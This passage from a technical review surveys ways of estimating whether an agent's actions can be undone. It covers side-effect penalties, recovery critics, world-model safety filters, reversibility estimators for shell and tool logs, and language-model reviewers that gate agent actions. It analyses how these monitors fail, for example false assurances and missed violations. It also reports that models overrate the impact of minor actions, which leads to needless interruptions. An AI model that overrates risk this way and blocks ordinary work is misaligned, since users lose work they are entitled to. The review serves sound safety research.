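Requiring a return to the start rules out many ordinary tasks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They penalize the agent for the options it destroys instead of forbidding irreversible actions. The agent can then break the eggs if the omelette is worth the penalty, and still walk around a vase to avoid breaking it if that takes only a little longer.

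They first define how reachable a state *y* is from a state *x*:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from *x* to *y*, and γ_r is a discount between 0 and 1. When γ_r = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting from *x* to *y* under any policy. A smaller γ_r makes states that take more steps to reach count as less reachable.

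The simplest penalty would be one minus the reachability of the earlier state. It reaches its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by checking every state. It compares the current state *x* with a baseline *b*, the state that the agent should have preserved. For each of the *n* possible states *y*, it takes the drop in reachability, counting any gain as zero, and then averages the results:

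$$\text{penalty}(x,b)=\frac1n\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}$$

The agent's reward at each step is its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty, where β sets how much side effects matter.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states. With γ_r = 1, each entry below is 1 if the agent can get from the state on the left to the state at the top.

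| From | Both intact | Only vase 1 broken | Only vase 2 broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Breaking vase 1 makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking both vases makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. The simple penalty would be 1 in both cases.

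The measure is less sensitive to large losses than this example suggests. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so breaking *k* vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2^*k*. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase and 0.992 for seven, and breaking another ninety-three adds less than 0.01. The formula weights all states equally, but people value access to some states far more than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

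The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. The researchers tried the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, and a "stepwise" baseline in which the agent does nothing only at the latest step. They ran agents in three small gridworlds, each with a temptation:

- In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. An agent that must preserve the starting state has a reason to take the dish away.
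- In Vase, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. An agent compared with a world in which it did nothing has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.
- In Box, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner for good. A slightly longer route leaves it movable.

The scores below are for relative reachability, averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as desired, and 0 means it gave in to the temptation.

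| Gridworld | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | Good | 0 with discounting | Good |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The simple penalty scored 0 in Box with every baseline. The Sushi result also counts against reset policies, which use the starting state as their baseline. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem with databases. If an agent undoes its work by dropping a table it created, the database can look exactly as it did at the start, but any row someone else has since added to that table is lost.

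The stepwise baseline also has a weakness. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent's actions are compared with that crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

In the gridworlds, the agent had to learn reachability from experience. Its table started with every state marked unreachable from every other, and each observed move corrected some of the entries. A newly discovered move, even a step to the left, therefore looks irreversible until the agent has seen a way back. A weak reset policy produces the same false alarm, but here the starting values cause it. The table also assumes that moves have fixed outcomes, and it needs an entry for every pair of states, so its exact form can't be used beyond toy problems.

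As with *Leave no Trace*, the scores measure behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues compared the agents with a performance function that the agents couldn't observe, and didn't report how closely the learned table matched true reachability. For each penalty in each gridworld, they chose the β with the highest average performance. The scores are therefore best cases, which makes the failures more informative, since they occurred at every β they tried.

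### Recovery critics

For a robot reaching into a stack of blocks, a full reset is often more than it needs. If it is about to topple the stack, it can simply back off. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, pair a task policy with a recovery policy that only has to get the agent away from danger. A network called a safety critic decides which of them acts. It estimates the chance that the agent will violate a constraint, such as hitting a wall, and gives less weight to violations further in the future:

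$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\,c_{t'}\Big]$$

Here *c* is 1 at a step that violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at the first violation. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead.

The critic starts from recorded data that deliberately includes failures. For a task of pulling one block out from among others, the data had 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained violations. The method still worked well with 1,000 steps but got much worse with fewer. The recorded failures reduce the problem that Eysenbach and colleagues conceded, because the agent doesn't have to discover every danger itself, but someone still has to cause those failures.

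*POLAR* groups risk critics with reset value functions and precedence as ways of learning reversibility. This grouping is only partly fair, because the risk critic of Thananjeyan and colleagues estimates whether the agent can avoid particular labelled failures. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file would get a low risk score unless deletion was one of those failures.

They compared the method with five earlier approaches to safe learning on six simulated tasks, and with fewer alternatives on a surgical robot that steered around obstacles using camera images. The score was the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to each count. The method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot, where each algorithm had three runs. The ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. For example, with ten successes, a single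 violation halves the score from 11 to 5.5.

The violations are real outcomes, so they are better evidence than an agent's reward. Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation happened. If it was, the critic had detected the danger, but too late or to no effect; if it wasn't, the critic had failed to detect it. They built two versions of the recovery policy, one that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to actions and one that doesn't.

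| Task | Recovery policy in control, without a model | Recovery policy in control, with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not run |

In the simpler simulations, the critic usually gave a warning, and the researchers suggest that it could call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn. But on the physical robot, the setting closest to real use, the critic wrongly indicated that there was no danger in every recorded violation.

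The settings may explain some of the misses. The researchers tuned γ_risk between 0.5 and 0.85 and the threshold between 0.05 and 0.35, depending on the task. In the maze they used 0.5 and 0.15, so a collision that is certain to happen in three steps has a risk of 0.5³ = 0.125, which is too low to be flagged. By the same calculation, the robot's critic could flag a certain collision at most five steps ahead, and no task's settings allowed more than eight. A collision can become unavoidable well before that. Raising γ_risk gives earlier warning, but when the researchers raised it too far, high risk values covered so much of the map that the estimates barely distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

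### Reachability inside a world model

Control engineers have an exact way to find states that are past saving, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It normally requires equations for how the system moves, and nobody has convenient equations for an open bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the equations with a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next. It compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state *z*, and predicts the next latent state *z′* from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed supplies a margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative for failures. The program then looks for a value *V* that satisfies

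$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Suppose ℓ is −1 when sweets are on the table and +1 otherwise. The spilled state has a value of −1. If the robot has just yanked the bag up too fast, nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ is still +1. But every available action leads to a spill, so the maximum over actions is −1, and so is *V*. If the robot is holding the bag steady, it can keep doing so, and *V* is +1. A negative value therefore means that failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. At run time, a safety filter lets the robot follow its usual policy until the value nears zero, then switches to the safest action.

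Nakamura and colleagues ran an unusually strict test of this. They simulated a car that moves at a fixed 1 metre per second and can only steer, so it can't avoid a crash if it points straight at an obstacle from too close. With a turning radius of 0.8 metres and an obstacle of radius 0.5 metres, that distance is about half a metre from the obstacle's edge. Because the car has only three state variables, a numerical method can compute the right answer over a fine grid of states. They report an F1 score of 0.984 for their safety monitor (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases caught, and 1 is perfect), and 63.6% fewer safety failures than a robot policy that had learned by imitation. They point out that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the data that trained the world model and the classifier.

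Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, examine what happens outside that data. They trained a world model on recordings in which the car never entered a certain forbidden region. When they used the model to simulate driving into the region, it predicted that the car would jump out to a safe place. The filter was trained on these predictions, so it treated a state from which the car could not avoid failure as safe. The error is similar to an overconfident reset value, except that here the world model itself predicts an escape that does not exist.

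They address this by treating unfamiliar situations as failures. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state, and measure how much the networks disagree, using a measure that excludes ordinary randomness. If the disagreement *u* exceeds a threshold, the margin becomes negative and the filter steers away, regardless of the classifier's output. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to limit how often familiar situations exceed it.

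To test this, they trained on 1,000 drives that never entered the failure region, so every failure was unfamiliar. They then checked the value function against the grid solution. In the table, a false alarm is a safe state that the filter classifies as doomed, and a false assurance is a doomed state that it classifies as safe.

| How the filter detects unfamiliar states | False alarms | False assurances |
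|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement, calibrated threshold | 7% | 5% |
| Same, threshold raised by 0.3 | 2% | 57% |
| Same, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 15% | 4% |
| Simple variance of the ensemble's predictions | 12% | 3% |
| How common the latent state is in the training data | 1% | 44% |
| How common the latent state and action are together | 2% | 13% |

This is the closest thing to a proper accuracy test of these estimators, because it includes both error rates, measured against a known answer. A modest change in the threshold raised false assurances from 5% to 57%. Judging by the latent state alone also did badly, because a world model tends to turn a strange situation into a familiar-looking one. The advantage over simple variance was small. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and doomed states labelled correctly, was 0.94 compared with 0.93 for variance.

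Caution has a drawback in a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm takes the middle block from a stack of three. Each row covers 1,000 attempts.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| With ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| With simple variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

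The filter with ensemble disagreement had a third fewer failures than the ordinary filter, but about five times as many overrides. This task has no grid solution, so nobody knows how many of the overrides were necessary. The methods also rank differently in the two tables. Simple variance almost matched the calibrated method on the car, but here it left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished.

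The conformal guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, which can happen when all the networks in the ensemble make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues add that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation, and say they offer no guarantee for the filter as a whole.

Later work relaxes some of the fixed settings. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that lets the user specify what to avoid at run time by supplying an image of it, while the filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts its caution to the prediction errors it observes as it runs. Neither change helps if the latent state omits information needed to judge safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters fail in this case, and warns that a certificate for the latent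 state doesn't automatically hold for the real system. The paper compares three ways to use safety labels: training a classifier on a finished world model, using the labels while training the world model, and giving them to a separate encoder. With the conformal bound held equal, it measures how much the filters overlap and how often each refuses an action. Refusal counts can rank filters by caution, but they don't show whether a filter that refuses more often is catching more doomed actions or blocking more harmless ones.

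## Applying these estimators to tool and shell logs

Researchers have trained precedence and reachability estimators on puzzles, simulated robots and camera images. In a gridworld, the positions of the agent and the objects make up the complete state. The agent passes through the same states thousands of times, and if it moves at random, it often undoes its last step by accident. An AI agent's log of commands, tool calls and text output doesn't contain the complete state or this much repetition, and agents rarely delete a file and then restore it by accident.

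### An invented log of deleted files

Suppose an agent deletes a file in each of 100 sessions. Git tracks the file, and it has no uncommitted edits. In four of the sessions the agent later runs `git restore`, and the file comes back every time. (These numbers, and all the others about deleted files below, are invented.)

A precedence estimator counts ordered pairs of states. Each of the 100 sessions contains one pair in which the file is present first and gone later, and the four restorations add four pairs in the opposite order. The precedence is therefore 100/104 = 0.96, so at a threshold of 0.9 the estimator flags the deletion as irreversible. This is a false alarm, since one command would have restored any of the 100 files.

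The estimate is very different if we count recovery attempts, because all four succeeded. Four successes don't prove that restoration always works. One way to express the remaining doubt is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then update it on the data. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the posterior mean is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.995.

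The running count in *Learning to Undo* divides by all deletions, not just those the agent tried to undo, so it would settle around 4/100 = 0.04 if every restoration fell within its deadline. That is a fair estimate of how often this agent undoes a deletion, but a user deciding whether to allow one would rather know how often an attempt to undo it succeeds.

With so little data, the better estimate might not change what the agent does. An estimated success rate of 0.83 leaves a 17% chance of loss, so an agent that asks before acting whenever the chance exceeds 1% would still ask. Lowering the estimated chance of loss to 1% would take 98 successful restorations and no failures, or about 2,450 sessions at four restorations per 100 sessions.

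The attempts may also be a biased sample. Suppose that 40 of the 100 files had uncommitted edits, so `git restore` could fully recover only 60. If the agent ran the command only on files it knew were clean, the log would still show four successes out of four. More such data would make the error worse. After 98 successes, the interval would start at 0.96, although the true rate across all deletions is 0.6.

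Suppose that in a second log of 100 sessions, Git doesn't track the file and nobody has a copy. The program that prepares the data records only whether something exists at the file's path. In 90 of the sessions, a script later creates an empty file with the same name. The precedence is 100/190 = 0.53, close to the 0.5 of a perfectly reversible action, even though the content is permanently lost. Counting returns is no safer, because the program records all 90 recreations as returns. The estimated chance of loss is 1.1%, almost low enough for the agent to delete the file without asking.

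The results depend on what the program records as the state. In the table, a "return" is a session in which the original state occurs again after the deletion.

| What the state records | Tracked file: precedence | Tracked file: returns | Untracked file: precedence | Untracked file: returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the path exists | 0.96 | 4 | 0.53 | 90 |
| Path and content | 0.96 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
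| Path, content and modification time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Recording the content corrects the wrongly reassuring estimate for the untracked file. It doesn't correct the estimate for the tracked file, which is wrong because the agent rarely tried to undo the deletion. Adding the modification time makes the estimates worse, because a restored file then never counts as the same file.

### What to record as the state

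File contents are easier to cover than external systems. *Belayer* (2026), a tool for recovering from crashes while training agents, divides an agent's environment into the files in its container (an isolated copy of an operating system), the running programs, and external systems. It blocks any action that would change an external system. This is sensible for training, but the resulting logs would contain no sent emails or settled payments, which are some of the actions that people most want a reversibility estimator to recognize.

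Other recovery tools cover even less. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's working folder as the agent works and can return to any saved point. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, or restore the state of running programs. If a data scientist used the saved folders as states, a command that edits a file and also posts a message would look fully reversible after a rewind.

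Even a complete log may not show what happened. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a trace may record a call whose external effect remains uncertain. For example, if a payment request times out, the customer may or may not have been charged. An estimator that treats the timeout as "no change" will learn that payments that time out are harmless, even though some may have gone through.

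Screenshots have a similar problem. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They warn that a hidden configuration file can change while the screen stays the same. They therefore count an agent as having returned to an earlier state only if the screen matches and the task still succeeds when they replay the actions that originally followed that state.

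In the example of the untracked file, this test would detect the empty replacement if a later step reads the file, but not otherwise. It is therefore good at detecting damage that affects the current task, but may miss damage elsewhere on the computer.

Bang and colleagues compared their test with people's judgments of whether the agent had returned to its earlier state. The test matched people's judgments better than a version without the screen comparison in 82% of cases, and better than a version without the replay in 63%. It matched them better than GPT-5.4 as the judge in only 54% of cases, which isn't clearly better than chance with 50 samples.

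Logs can also record too much. Timestamps cause the same problem as a clock in a gridworld, and removing them from a shell log isn't enough, because the command history and most log files also only grow. A precedence estimator could order almost any two moments in a session by the length of the history, without learning anything about files. Someone has to decide which changes matter, and the right choice varies with the action. In controlled tests, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on what had been captured beforehand, what changed later, how an editor stored its drafts and which recovery route they tried.

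### Getting the same state more than once

Counting methods need the same state and action to occur repeatedly. On a real computer, the exact combination of files, programs and open windows may never recur, so scores from the method in *Learning to Undo* would mostly stay close to their starting value. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting score of 0.5, an action seen once scores 0.55 if the agent undid it and 0.45 if it didn't. *Learning to Undo* treats the starting value as a choice about risk, with 0 for a pessimist and 1 for an optimist. In a log where nearly everything happens once, that choice would largely determine the results.

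One way around this is to describe each action by a few features that recur. For a deletion, these might be whether Git tracks the file, whether it has uncommitted edits and whether a backup exists. A program can then pool thousands of deletions from different projects. However, whoever chose those features already knows what makes a deletion reversible, and could instead write a rule that `git restore` will recover any tracked file with no uncommitted edits. Learning is more useful when nobody knows the relevant features, as with an unfamiliar company's internal tools. But a neural network would then have to find them in raw text, which takes more varied data.

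Another way is to return the computer to the same state on purpose. If a virtual machine saves its full state, including running programs, researchers can restart from the same point as often as they like. Replaying the recorded actions uses fewer resources but is riskier. *Belayer* warns that many actions aren't safe to repeat, because a second run may duplicate a lasting effect or act on a half-updated system.

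Web pages add another difficulty, because the same click can lead to different results. *WebOperator* (2025), a web agent that searches possible sequences of actions, replays its steps in a separate browser tab and compares the page with a stored snapshot before each one. Bang and colleagues replay each successful run several times and keep only those that succeed every time. This gives them clean data but removes the actions whose results vary, so an estimator trained on it would never learn which recoveries work only some of the time.

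The guarantee in *There Is No Turning Back* does not hold here either, because it requires every available action to have some minimum probability. A gridworld has four or five actions, but a shell accepts any string of text, so the minimum probability of typing exactly `git restore notes.txt` is practically zero. Even a score of zero from a very long shell log would therefore not prove that a deletion is permanent.

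### Logs in which somebody tries to undo things

Agents seldom return to an earlier state unless told to. Bang and colleagues had agents continue from states where an error had already occurred. The strongest open model in their test, EvoCUA-32B, went back to the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. When they gave an agent the target state and asked it to go back, success rose by an average of 17.86%, apparently in percentage points, across the agents and the two operating systems. Models with extra training on computer tasks gained much less. The researchers suggest that training only on runs that move toward a goal may weaken the ability to retrace steps.

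Precedence scores depend on how often the agent undoes its actions. A prompt that raised the share of deletions the agent undoes from 1% to 20% would therefore raise a deletion's reversibility score more than fifteenfold, even though the computer stayed the same.

Some logs contain many attempts to undo actions. *BEAP-Agent* (2026), which operates graphical interfaces, is built to backtrack when it goes wrong. It did so in 35.8% of tasks and reached a valid state in 65.5% of its attempts, taking 2.72 steps on average. In the Chrome browser, the success rate exceeded 80%. Such a log includes both the successes and the failures that an estimator needs, although a "valid" state may not be the one the agent left. The agent also backtracks through the same interface it uses for ordinary actions, so the log shows what clicks and keystrokes can undo.

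Logs from checkpointing systems are of limited use for training reversibility estimators. Zhuang and colleagues let the agent choose a saved point to return to. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, save the environment before every action and have a language model review the run from time to time. If the reviewer judges that the agent is stuck, another step selects the latest saved point that removes the obstacle. These logs contain many returns to earlier states, but the software performs them, and they should always work within the files it saves. An estimator trained on these logs would learn that deleting an untracked file is reversible, which is true while the checkpoints are running but wrong on a computer without them.

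The timing of rollbacks is also a poor label for irreversibility. The reviewer in Yu and colleagues' system looks for runs that have stopped making progress, and an agent can get stuck without doing anything irreversible. An agent can also send a disastrous email and go on to finish its task, in which case no rollback happens.

The length of the logs is another obstacle. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, runs averaged between 50.5 and 337.2 recorded events, depending on the model. An agent may delete a file early and restore it two hundred events later, when it discovers that it needs the file. A window of twenty steps would miss the restoration. A longer window would include it, but would also add many more pairs whose order has nothing to do with the deletion.

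### Estimators trained on software traces

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no precedence, reset or reachability estimator trained on web, terminal or API traces, though it may have missed some. Several projects come close.

The closest work is *When to Intervene?* (2026), which studies errors and self-recovery in language-model agents. It trains classifiers to predict whether an agent will recover after a mistake. Pretrained networks encode the task, the sequence of steps, the agent's recorded reasoning and the screenshots as vectors, which the classifiers take as input. Most of the classifiers are specific to the model that runs the agent, and a setting controls how much that model's own examples count in training compared with those from other models.

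That design makes sense because one model may recover where another fails. But it means the classifiers estimate what a particular agent will do, not whether a recovery path exists. If an agent tends to forget about `git restore`, a good classifier should predict that it won't get its deleted file back. This prediction is useful for deciding when to call a person, who could then restore the file in seconds, but it would be wrong to label the deletion itself "unrecoverable".

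*BacktrackAgent* (2025) presents an agent that operates mobile apps and has a module for detecting wrong actions. On one dataset, the module detected 43.58% of them, and 75.12% of its warnings were correct. The agent then fixed 38.93% of the detected errors. These figures don't measure how well the agent judges reversibility, because a wrong action can be easy to undo, such as opening the wrong menu, and a correct one can be irreversible, such as sending an email to the intended person.

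In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a recovery policy on terminal tasks. They collected failed attempts by a small model, saved the state of the virtual machine each time, and had a stronger model continue from that state. After filtering, about 10,000 successful recoveries remained. They used 6,000 of these as examples to imitate and the tasks from the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning, in which the model practised recovering from its own failures.

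| Training | Tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.2% |
| Imitating the recoveries | 25.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with recovery practice | 34.8% |

The final model still failed to recover from most errors. Its recovery rate was 32% or lower in all five error categories except mistakes in using commands.

An estimator trained only on the 10,000 recoveries would always predict success, because the filter removed every failure. The reinforcement-learning stage is a more promising source of training data. For each saved failure, the model makes 16 attempts to recover, and an automatic check marks each as a success or a failure. The share of successes directly estimates how likely this policy is to recover from that state. The researchers used the results to train the policy.

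Several things would have to change before these results could serve as reversibility labels. The check tests whether the agent completed the task, not whether it restored the earlier state, so an agent that rewrote a deleted file from memory could pass. Sixteen attempts also leave a lot of doubt. Even if all of them fail, the 95% interval for the true success rate still reaches almost 20% under a uniform prior. The saved state comes at the end of a failed attempt, after many actions, so it doesn't show which action caused the trouble.

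A set of runs designed around recovery might suit the purpose better. *UndoBench* (2026) covers 5,760 runs of tool-using agents and reports recovery separately for different degrees of reversibility. The runs average 160 per task, so the same situations should recur often. But because there are only 36 tasks, an estimator could learn which of them allow recovery without learning anything that applies to other tasks.

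Combining two of these methods would supply most of what is missing. The system of Yu and colleagues takes a checkpoint before every action, and the training of Xie and colleagues makes repeated recovery attempts from the state that follows an action. But at 16 attempts per action, a run of 50 actions would need 800 recovery attempts, and these would still give no information about anything outside the sandbox.

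## Asking a language model whether an action can be undone

An estimator trained on logs can't judge an action until an agent has taken it, usually many times. A language model can judge an action that nobody has logged, because its training text includes manuals, source code and forum posts about accidental deletions. A developer only has to describe the action and ask whether it can be undone. The quality of the answer depends partly on what the description includes.

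### What the model receives and returns

The shortest descriptions of an action contain a tool's name and the arguments the agent wants to give it. The reversibility critic in *POLAR* gets only these and must reply with one word, "reversible" or "irreversible".

You can't tell from the command `rm notes.txt` alone whether the deletion can be undone. Suppose an agent runs it in 100 projects, and Git can fully restore the file in 60 of them. A model given only the command can't tell the projects apart, so on average it will be right at most 60 times, even with complete knowledge of Git. The most useful answer would be "60%", which a one-word format doesn't allow.

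The output of `git status` would settle most of these cases. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has a model review some of the agent's actions, and that model can inspect the user's workspace before it decides. Documentation matters more for tools that the model can't have read about. If a company has its own tool called `archive_record`, the model can't tell from the name whether anybody can get the record back.

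Agents that work through a graphical interface need different inputs. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop computers, the reviewing model gets the user's instruction, the proposed actions, and either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (the text version of a screen that screen readers use). *CORA* (2026), a safety system for phone agents, tests leaving the proposed action out of the input. A screen with "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" buttons then gets the same risk score whichever button the agent is about to tap. At the strictest threshold, the system stopped 19.5% of actions for a further check when the proposed action was left out and 14.2% when it was included. At looser thresholds, including the action let slightly more harm through, at most 1.86% compared with 1.49%.

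Even a full description can describe the wrong action, because the software that runs an agent's commands sometimes alters them first. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from real sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent. Its shell tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. A model that reviews the command as the agent wrote it could therefore correctly judge a different command from the one that ran.

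Developers also differ in the answers they ask for, and many recent systems have no separate question about reversibility. *SeerGuard* (2026), a safety system for phone agents, prompts the model to predict what an action will do and then label it "safe" or "unsafe". Being hard to undo is one of several grounds for "unsafe". *OSGuard* prompts the model to block irreversible harm unless the user's instruction shows that the user intends it. Deleting a folder may then be allowed if the user asked for it and blocked otherwise, although the deletion is equally hard to undo in both cases. These designs are sensible for a guard, but the verdict doesn't show whether the model thinks the action can be undone.

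*Magentic-UI* (2025), an interface for supervising agents, uses a language model to judge only some actions. Its developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. The model reviews the "maybe" group, such as clicking a button, and decides whether the user must approve. Cursor also sends only a small share of actions to its reviewing model, since fixed lists of allowed commands and a sandbox cover many of the rest. In both systems, the model mostly reviews cases that simple rules couldn't settle, so its accuracy on all actions would poorly predict its performance.

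A model may also answer the same question differently on different runs, so Cursor repeats its test cases to catch inconsistent answers. A case that the model allows six times and blocks four times usually means that the policy or the prompt is underspecified. Repetition can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

### Judging actions on a phone

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2025; first posted in October 2024) is the most detailed test of these judgments on ordinary software. It examines whether language models understand the consequences of an agent's actions in mobile apps.

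They began with a list of ways in which an action can matter, one of which was reversibility. Their draft had three levels of it. After workshops with 12 experts on language models, AI safety and user interfaces, they settled on five:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Instantly reversible | Switching dark mode on or off |
| Multiple steps required | Restoring a deleted account after confirming ownership |
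| Multiple steps required, timely | Retracting a message within a two-minute limit |
| Multi-stage complexity | Cancelling an order, which is easy before shipping but needs a return afterwards |
| Irreversible without external actions | Deleting an account that only customer service can restore |

These labels overlap. For example, cancelling an order may take several steps, have a deadline and depend on the stage. No label covers something that nobody can undo, such as a stranger reading a message. The last label is closest to R3 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, where recovery needs another person's help.

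To collect examples, the researchers had 15 people operate a virtual iPhone through a web browser, with test accounts for most of 97 common apps. The participants looked for actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI agent. After working out how to do one, they described it and recorded the screens. This produced 250 recordings of about five screens each.

A team of 16 annotators then labelled the recordings, with two people labelling each one and a third settling any disagreements. After 41 recordings were dropped because the action was never completed, 209 remained. The annotators also labelled samples from two existing datasets, MoTIF and AndroidControl, which consist mostly of browsing and searching. They worked from the screens and the description, so their labels record how reversible an action looks to a person. They could not tell from a screenshot, for example, whether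 a company would really restore a deleted account.

The first two annotators agreed on reversibility (how hard an action would be to undo) in only 55.5% of cases. They agreed on the action's overall impact in 95.0% of cases and on what would be left behind after undoing it in 90.5%. The overlapping labels probably explain much of the disagreement on reversibility.

Some of that 55.5% agreement would have happened by chance. For example, if both annotators had picked "instantly reversible" at random for 60% of the recordings and each of the other labels for 10%, they would have agreed 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't report the actual shares, so the agreement beyond chance is unknown.

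When two annotators disagree, the final label can match at most one of them. The first pair agreed 55.5% of the time, so on average each annotator in it matched the final label at most 78% of the time (55.5% plus half of the remaining 44.5%). It would be unfair to expect a model to do much better.

The researchers tested GPT-4 in two versions, one given text and one given screenshots, along with Gemini 1.5 Flash, MM1.5 and Ferret-UI. The text versions got a list of the elements on each screen. The researchers used four kinds of prompt. The simplest asked only for the overall impact, so it didn't test reversibility. The second added the full list of categories and labels, the third also included worked examples with labels, and the fourth added step-by-step reasoning to those examples. The table shows the share of reversibility labels that exactly matched the annotators' final label.

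| Model | Categories only | With examples | With examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text | 47.39% | 54.55% | 53.93% |
| GPT-4, screenshots | 52.19% | 55.11% | 55.18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, text | 54.83% | 50.52% | 46.56% |
| MM1.5, screenshots | No usable answers | 60.81% | 65.18% |
| Ferret-UI, screenshots | No usable answers | 50.80% | 67.13% |

The best result is about 11 percentage points below the 78% ceiling, which sounds respectable, but I wouldn't trust it.

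About 85% of the recordings in this test are from the two older datasets, and most of those show people browsing or searching. One label probably fits most of them, so a model that always gave that label might do as well as the tested models or better. The paper doesn't report how such a model would score on reversibility. Ferret-UI, which has the highest score, often failed to give usable answers in other categories.

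The researchers tested overall impact on their own 209 recordings. Annotators rated 49.3% of them "moderate", so always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. Only six of the 20 combinations of model and prompt did better. The best, GPT-4 with screenshots and step-by-step reasoning, scored 58.37%.

The models often overrated the impact of minor actions. For example, GPT-4 with screenshots rated clearing a calculator's history as having significant impact even though the history was empty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be oversensitive to anything that deletes data, or that a prompt listing many possible consequences leads them to find some. They point out that an agent built on such judgments would interrupt people unnecessarily. These overratings aren't direct evidence that models mistake reversible actions for irreversible ones, because an action can have a large impact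 and still be easy to undo. The accuracy figures for reversibility don't separate that mistake from the opposite one.

The prompts may have caused some of the errors. The list of labels in the prompt leaves out "multiple steps required, timely", so a model given only that list couldn't choose the right answer for an action with a deadline. One worked example is a message telling your boss that you quit, in an app that allows retraction within two minutes. The effect of undoing this is labeled "returning to initial state", which is wrong if the boss has already read the message. Another example, a screenshot of a credit card number, has the same label, even though the reasoning below it says that deleting the screenshot doesn't undo the exposure. Examples like these could teach a model to say that an action can be fully undone when it can't.

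GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are several generations old, so these scores don't show how well current models would do. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the study with newer models and no similar study of shell commands or messages, though it may have missed some. The closest work on shell commands, *CARE* (2026), classifies a command's risk with a fixed list of about 250 command names and some extra rules. It gives `cp` and `mv` a risk weight of only 0.15, compared with 1 for formatting a disk, even though either command can overwrite the only copy of a file.

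### An AI-assisted review of draft labels

Waghmare and Sufi come closer to testing a model on tool calls, although they didn't set out to measure its accuracy. They drafted the labels in their registry with AI help, then picked 150 of the 536 tools for review, including every tool in R1 (restorable) and R2 (compensable).

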